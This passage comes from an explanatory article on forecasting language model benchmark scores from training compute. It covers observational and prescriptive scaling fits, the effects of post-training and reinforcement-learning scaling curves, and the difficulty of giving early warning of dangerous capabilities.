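| Unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian | Up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs (47 models) | The other 30 |
| Three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication | Up to 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs | Those above the cutoff |
| Agent tasks, which take many steps | The lower 90% by score | The top 10%, including GPT-4 |

The arithmetic cutoff is lower because, at the usual one, many models in the fit already had nearly perfect scores, which made the prediction trivial. The agent tests have no compute cutoff because developers hadn't disclosed the compute of the proprietary models. Ruan and colleagues chose the cutoffs to make a fair test and didn't look for the lowest one that works, so none of them is a reliability threshold.

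The forecasts were accurate on tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, sometimes even when the models in the fit scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models. The formulas still predicted the results well, even though the new models included Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 450 times the compute of the usual cutoff.

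However, the method needs S for the model whose score it predicts. To forecast GPT-4's score on agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. A developer who hasn't yet trained the large model would first have to forecast its scores on those simpler tests from compute, which is the original problem. The method is more useful for predicting performance on an expensive test once a model exists.

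### The best score a compute budget can buy

A different way to use released models is to estimate the highest score that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit this curve to models that have been through post-training, the further training that follows pretraining:

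q(C) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

q is the score that 98% of models with compute C fall at or below, y₀ and L set the bottom and height of the S-curve, and a and b set its position and steepness. Using the 98% level instead of the maximum reduces the influence of a few odd results. The data cover about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve holds over time. They divided the models on a public ranking into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve to each period, and checked it against the models in the next.

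| Test | Estimated attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Did the curve hold in the next period? |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56% | Yes |
| MuSR | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | 42% | Yes |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Mostly, with some early drift |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | No, scores kept rising |

"Yes" means that the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because a curve with 4% of models above it would pass, even though that is twice the intended share. Averaged over all six tests, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Using compute therefore improved the estimate, but the curve looks stable partly because it is set at a level that few models exceed.

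The mathematics result shows how quickly better training can make such a curve obsolete. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% in the earliest data to 94% in the latest on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this growth may come from training on more tokens, which raises compute without changing model size, so the MMLU-Pro increase doesn't contradict the stable MMLU-Pro curve.

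These tests also don't measure extrapolation to larger models. Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only over the range of compute that both periods covered. They showed that a curve can hold for newer models within that range, but a developer planning a run ten times larger needs different evidence.

### What pretraining compute leaves out

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their laws to models that had only been pretrained, and they warn that later training can change the scores. After pretraining, developers teach a model to follow instructions and often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that succeeds when the model attempts tasks. Users may also give the finished model tools or let it reason for longer. A formula whose only input is pretraining compute doesn't include any of these factors.

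Post-training can change a score as much as a large increase in pretraining compute. For example, if post-training raises a model's GSM8K score from 50% to 75%, the same gain on the fitted Apple curve would take about 11 times more pretraining compute.

Post-training raises scores more on some tasks than on others. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues find that models straight from pretraining already score close to the attainable limit on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro. These models score far below the limit on MATH and IFEval, so a forecast for those two tests based only on pretrained models would be much too low.

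The benefit can also depend on model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes ending the pretraining of some models with a short phase that included practice problems from GSM8K and MATH. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results on the two tests by 24.0% and 6.4%, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Giving the small models this extra practice would raise the low end of the curve but not the high end, so the fitted slope would be too shallow.

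Some techniques applied when a model is run have predictable effects. Ruan and colleagues forecast the gains larger models would get on GSM8K from writing out their reasoning and from combining five sampled answers. Writing out the reasoning helped more as models became more capable, but the trend was weaker for combining answers. A law fitted to scores without these techniques would miss both the gain and its growth with scale.

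### When reinforcement learning becomes predictable

Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, in which C is the compute spent on that stage alone. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-curve for the share of problems solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the level the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. The researchers measured progress every 100 training steps with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. Fits were more stable when they left out the earliest part of training, and they usually started the fit after about 1,500 GPU hours.

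This is the point in a training run after which the rest of the curve becomes easier to predict. Apple's similar threshold concerns how large the small models must be, so the two aren't interchangeable. The held-out problems came from the same source as the training problems, so the result doesn't show when scores on other benchmarks become predictable.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. The S-curve's plateau is hard to estimate because researchers often lack the compute to reach it. Both laws fitted the observed part of training with an average R² above 0.99. For mathematics and the average score, their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but forecasts for coding and planning varied more.

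A factor of two is too small a range to show which law is right. Suppose a model starts at 20% and the S-curve levels off at 80%, with B equal to 1. The simpler law below matches the S-curve's score and slope at the halfway point.

| Compute relative to the halfway point | S-curve | Simpler law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 75% | 85% |
| 100 | 79% | 119% |

The two laws' predictions agree at twice the compute but differ by ten points at ten times the compute. At 100 times, the simpler law predicts an impossible score. A developer forecasting a frontier model would need this curve as well as one for pretraining, and can't start measuring it on the large model until pretraining is far enough along.

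### Forecasting dangerous capabilities

Developers would most like early warning of abilities that small models don't have, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack. Small models may all score zero on tests of such abilities, yet score very differently once scaled up. Suppose one model succeeds on 0.01% of attempts and another on 0.5%. Each would more likely than not score zero on a test of 100 tasks. If both follow the Apple law with α = 0.3, 100 times the compute would raise the first model's score to 10% and the second's to 26%.

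More attempts can reveal such differences, as they did for GPT-4 on HumanEval, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. To measure a success rate of 0.01% with a standard error one tenth as large, a researcher needs about 100 successes, or a million attempts. That may be practical for short programming problems with automatic checks, but it is much less so for tasks that take an agent hours or need an expert to grade them.

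Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* concludes that forecasting performance on a benchmark requires some existing progress on it, because scores can rise too steeply to predict far ahead from models that do poorly. Averaging over many tasks makes forecasting easier but is of limited use for safety, because an accurate forecast of a model's average ability in computer security can still fail to predict the one skill that makes an attack possible.

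Replacing the score with a smoother measure can help, but the best measure varies by task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extrapolates the training curve of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, in three ways. On ARC-Challenge, the typical error was 0.02 for the proposed proxy, 0.07 for a curve fitted to accuracy and 0.13 for one fitted to loss. On ARC-Easy, the order was reversed. A safety team forecasting a new ability can't know in advance which measure will predict it best.

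Researchers can't measure a reliability threshold for predicting an ability that no model has yet, even if their forecast is good. They can test the forecasting method on abilities that models have already acquired, but to avoid a biased sample they would also have to include abilities that people expected and that didn't appear. The method's success rate would apply to the new ability only if that ability develops in a similar way.

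A 10% error limit is also a poor definition of success here. A safety team mainly needs to know the chance that a model will exceed a level considered dangerous, and a large underestimate is worse than an equally large overestimate. A method could meet this limit on nine abilities out of ten and badly underestimate the tenth, which might be the dangerous one.

Developers can shorten the extrapolation by testing each new model before training a much larger one, and by testing checkpoints during the large run. Getting from Apple's largest run to the compute of Grok 4 would take five steps if each step increased compute at most tenfold. But a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may lack abilities that post-training later brings out, so developers would have to do some post-training on the checkpoint before testing it.
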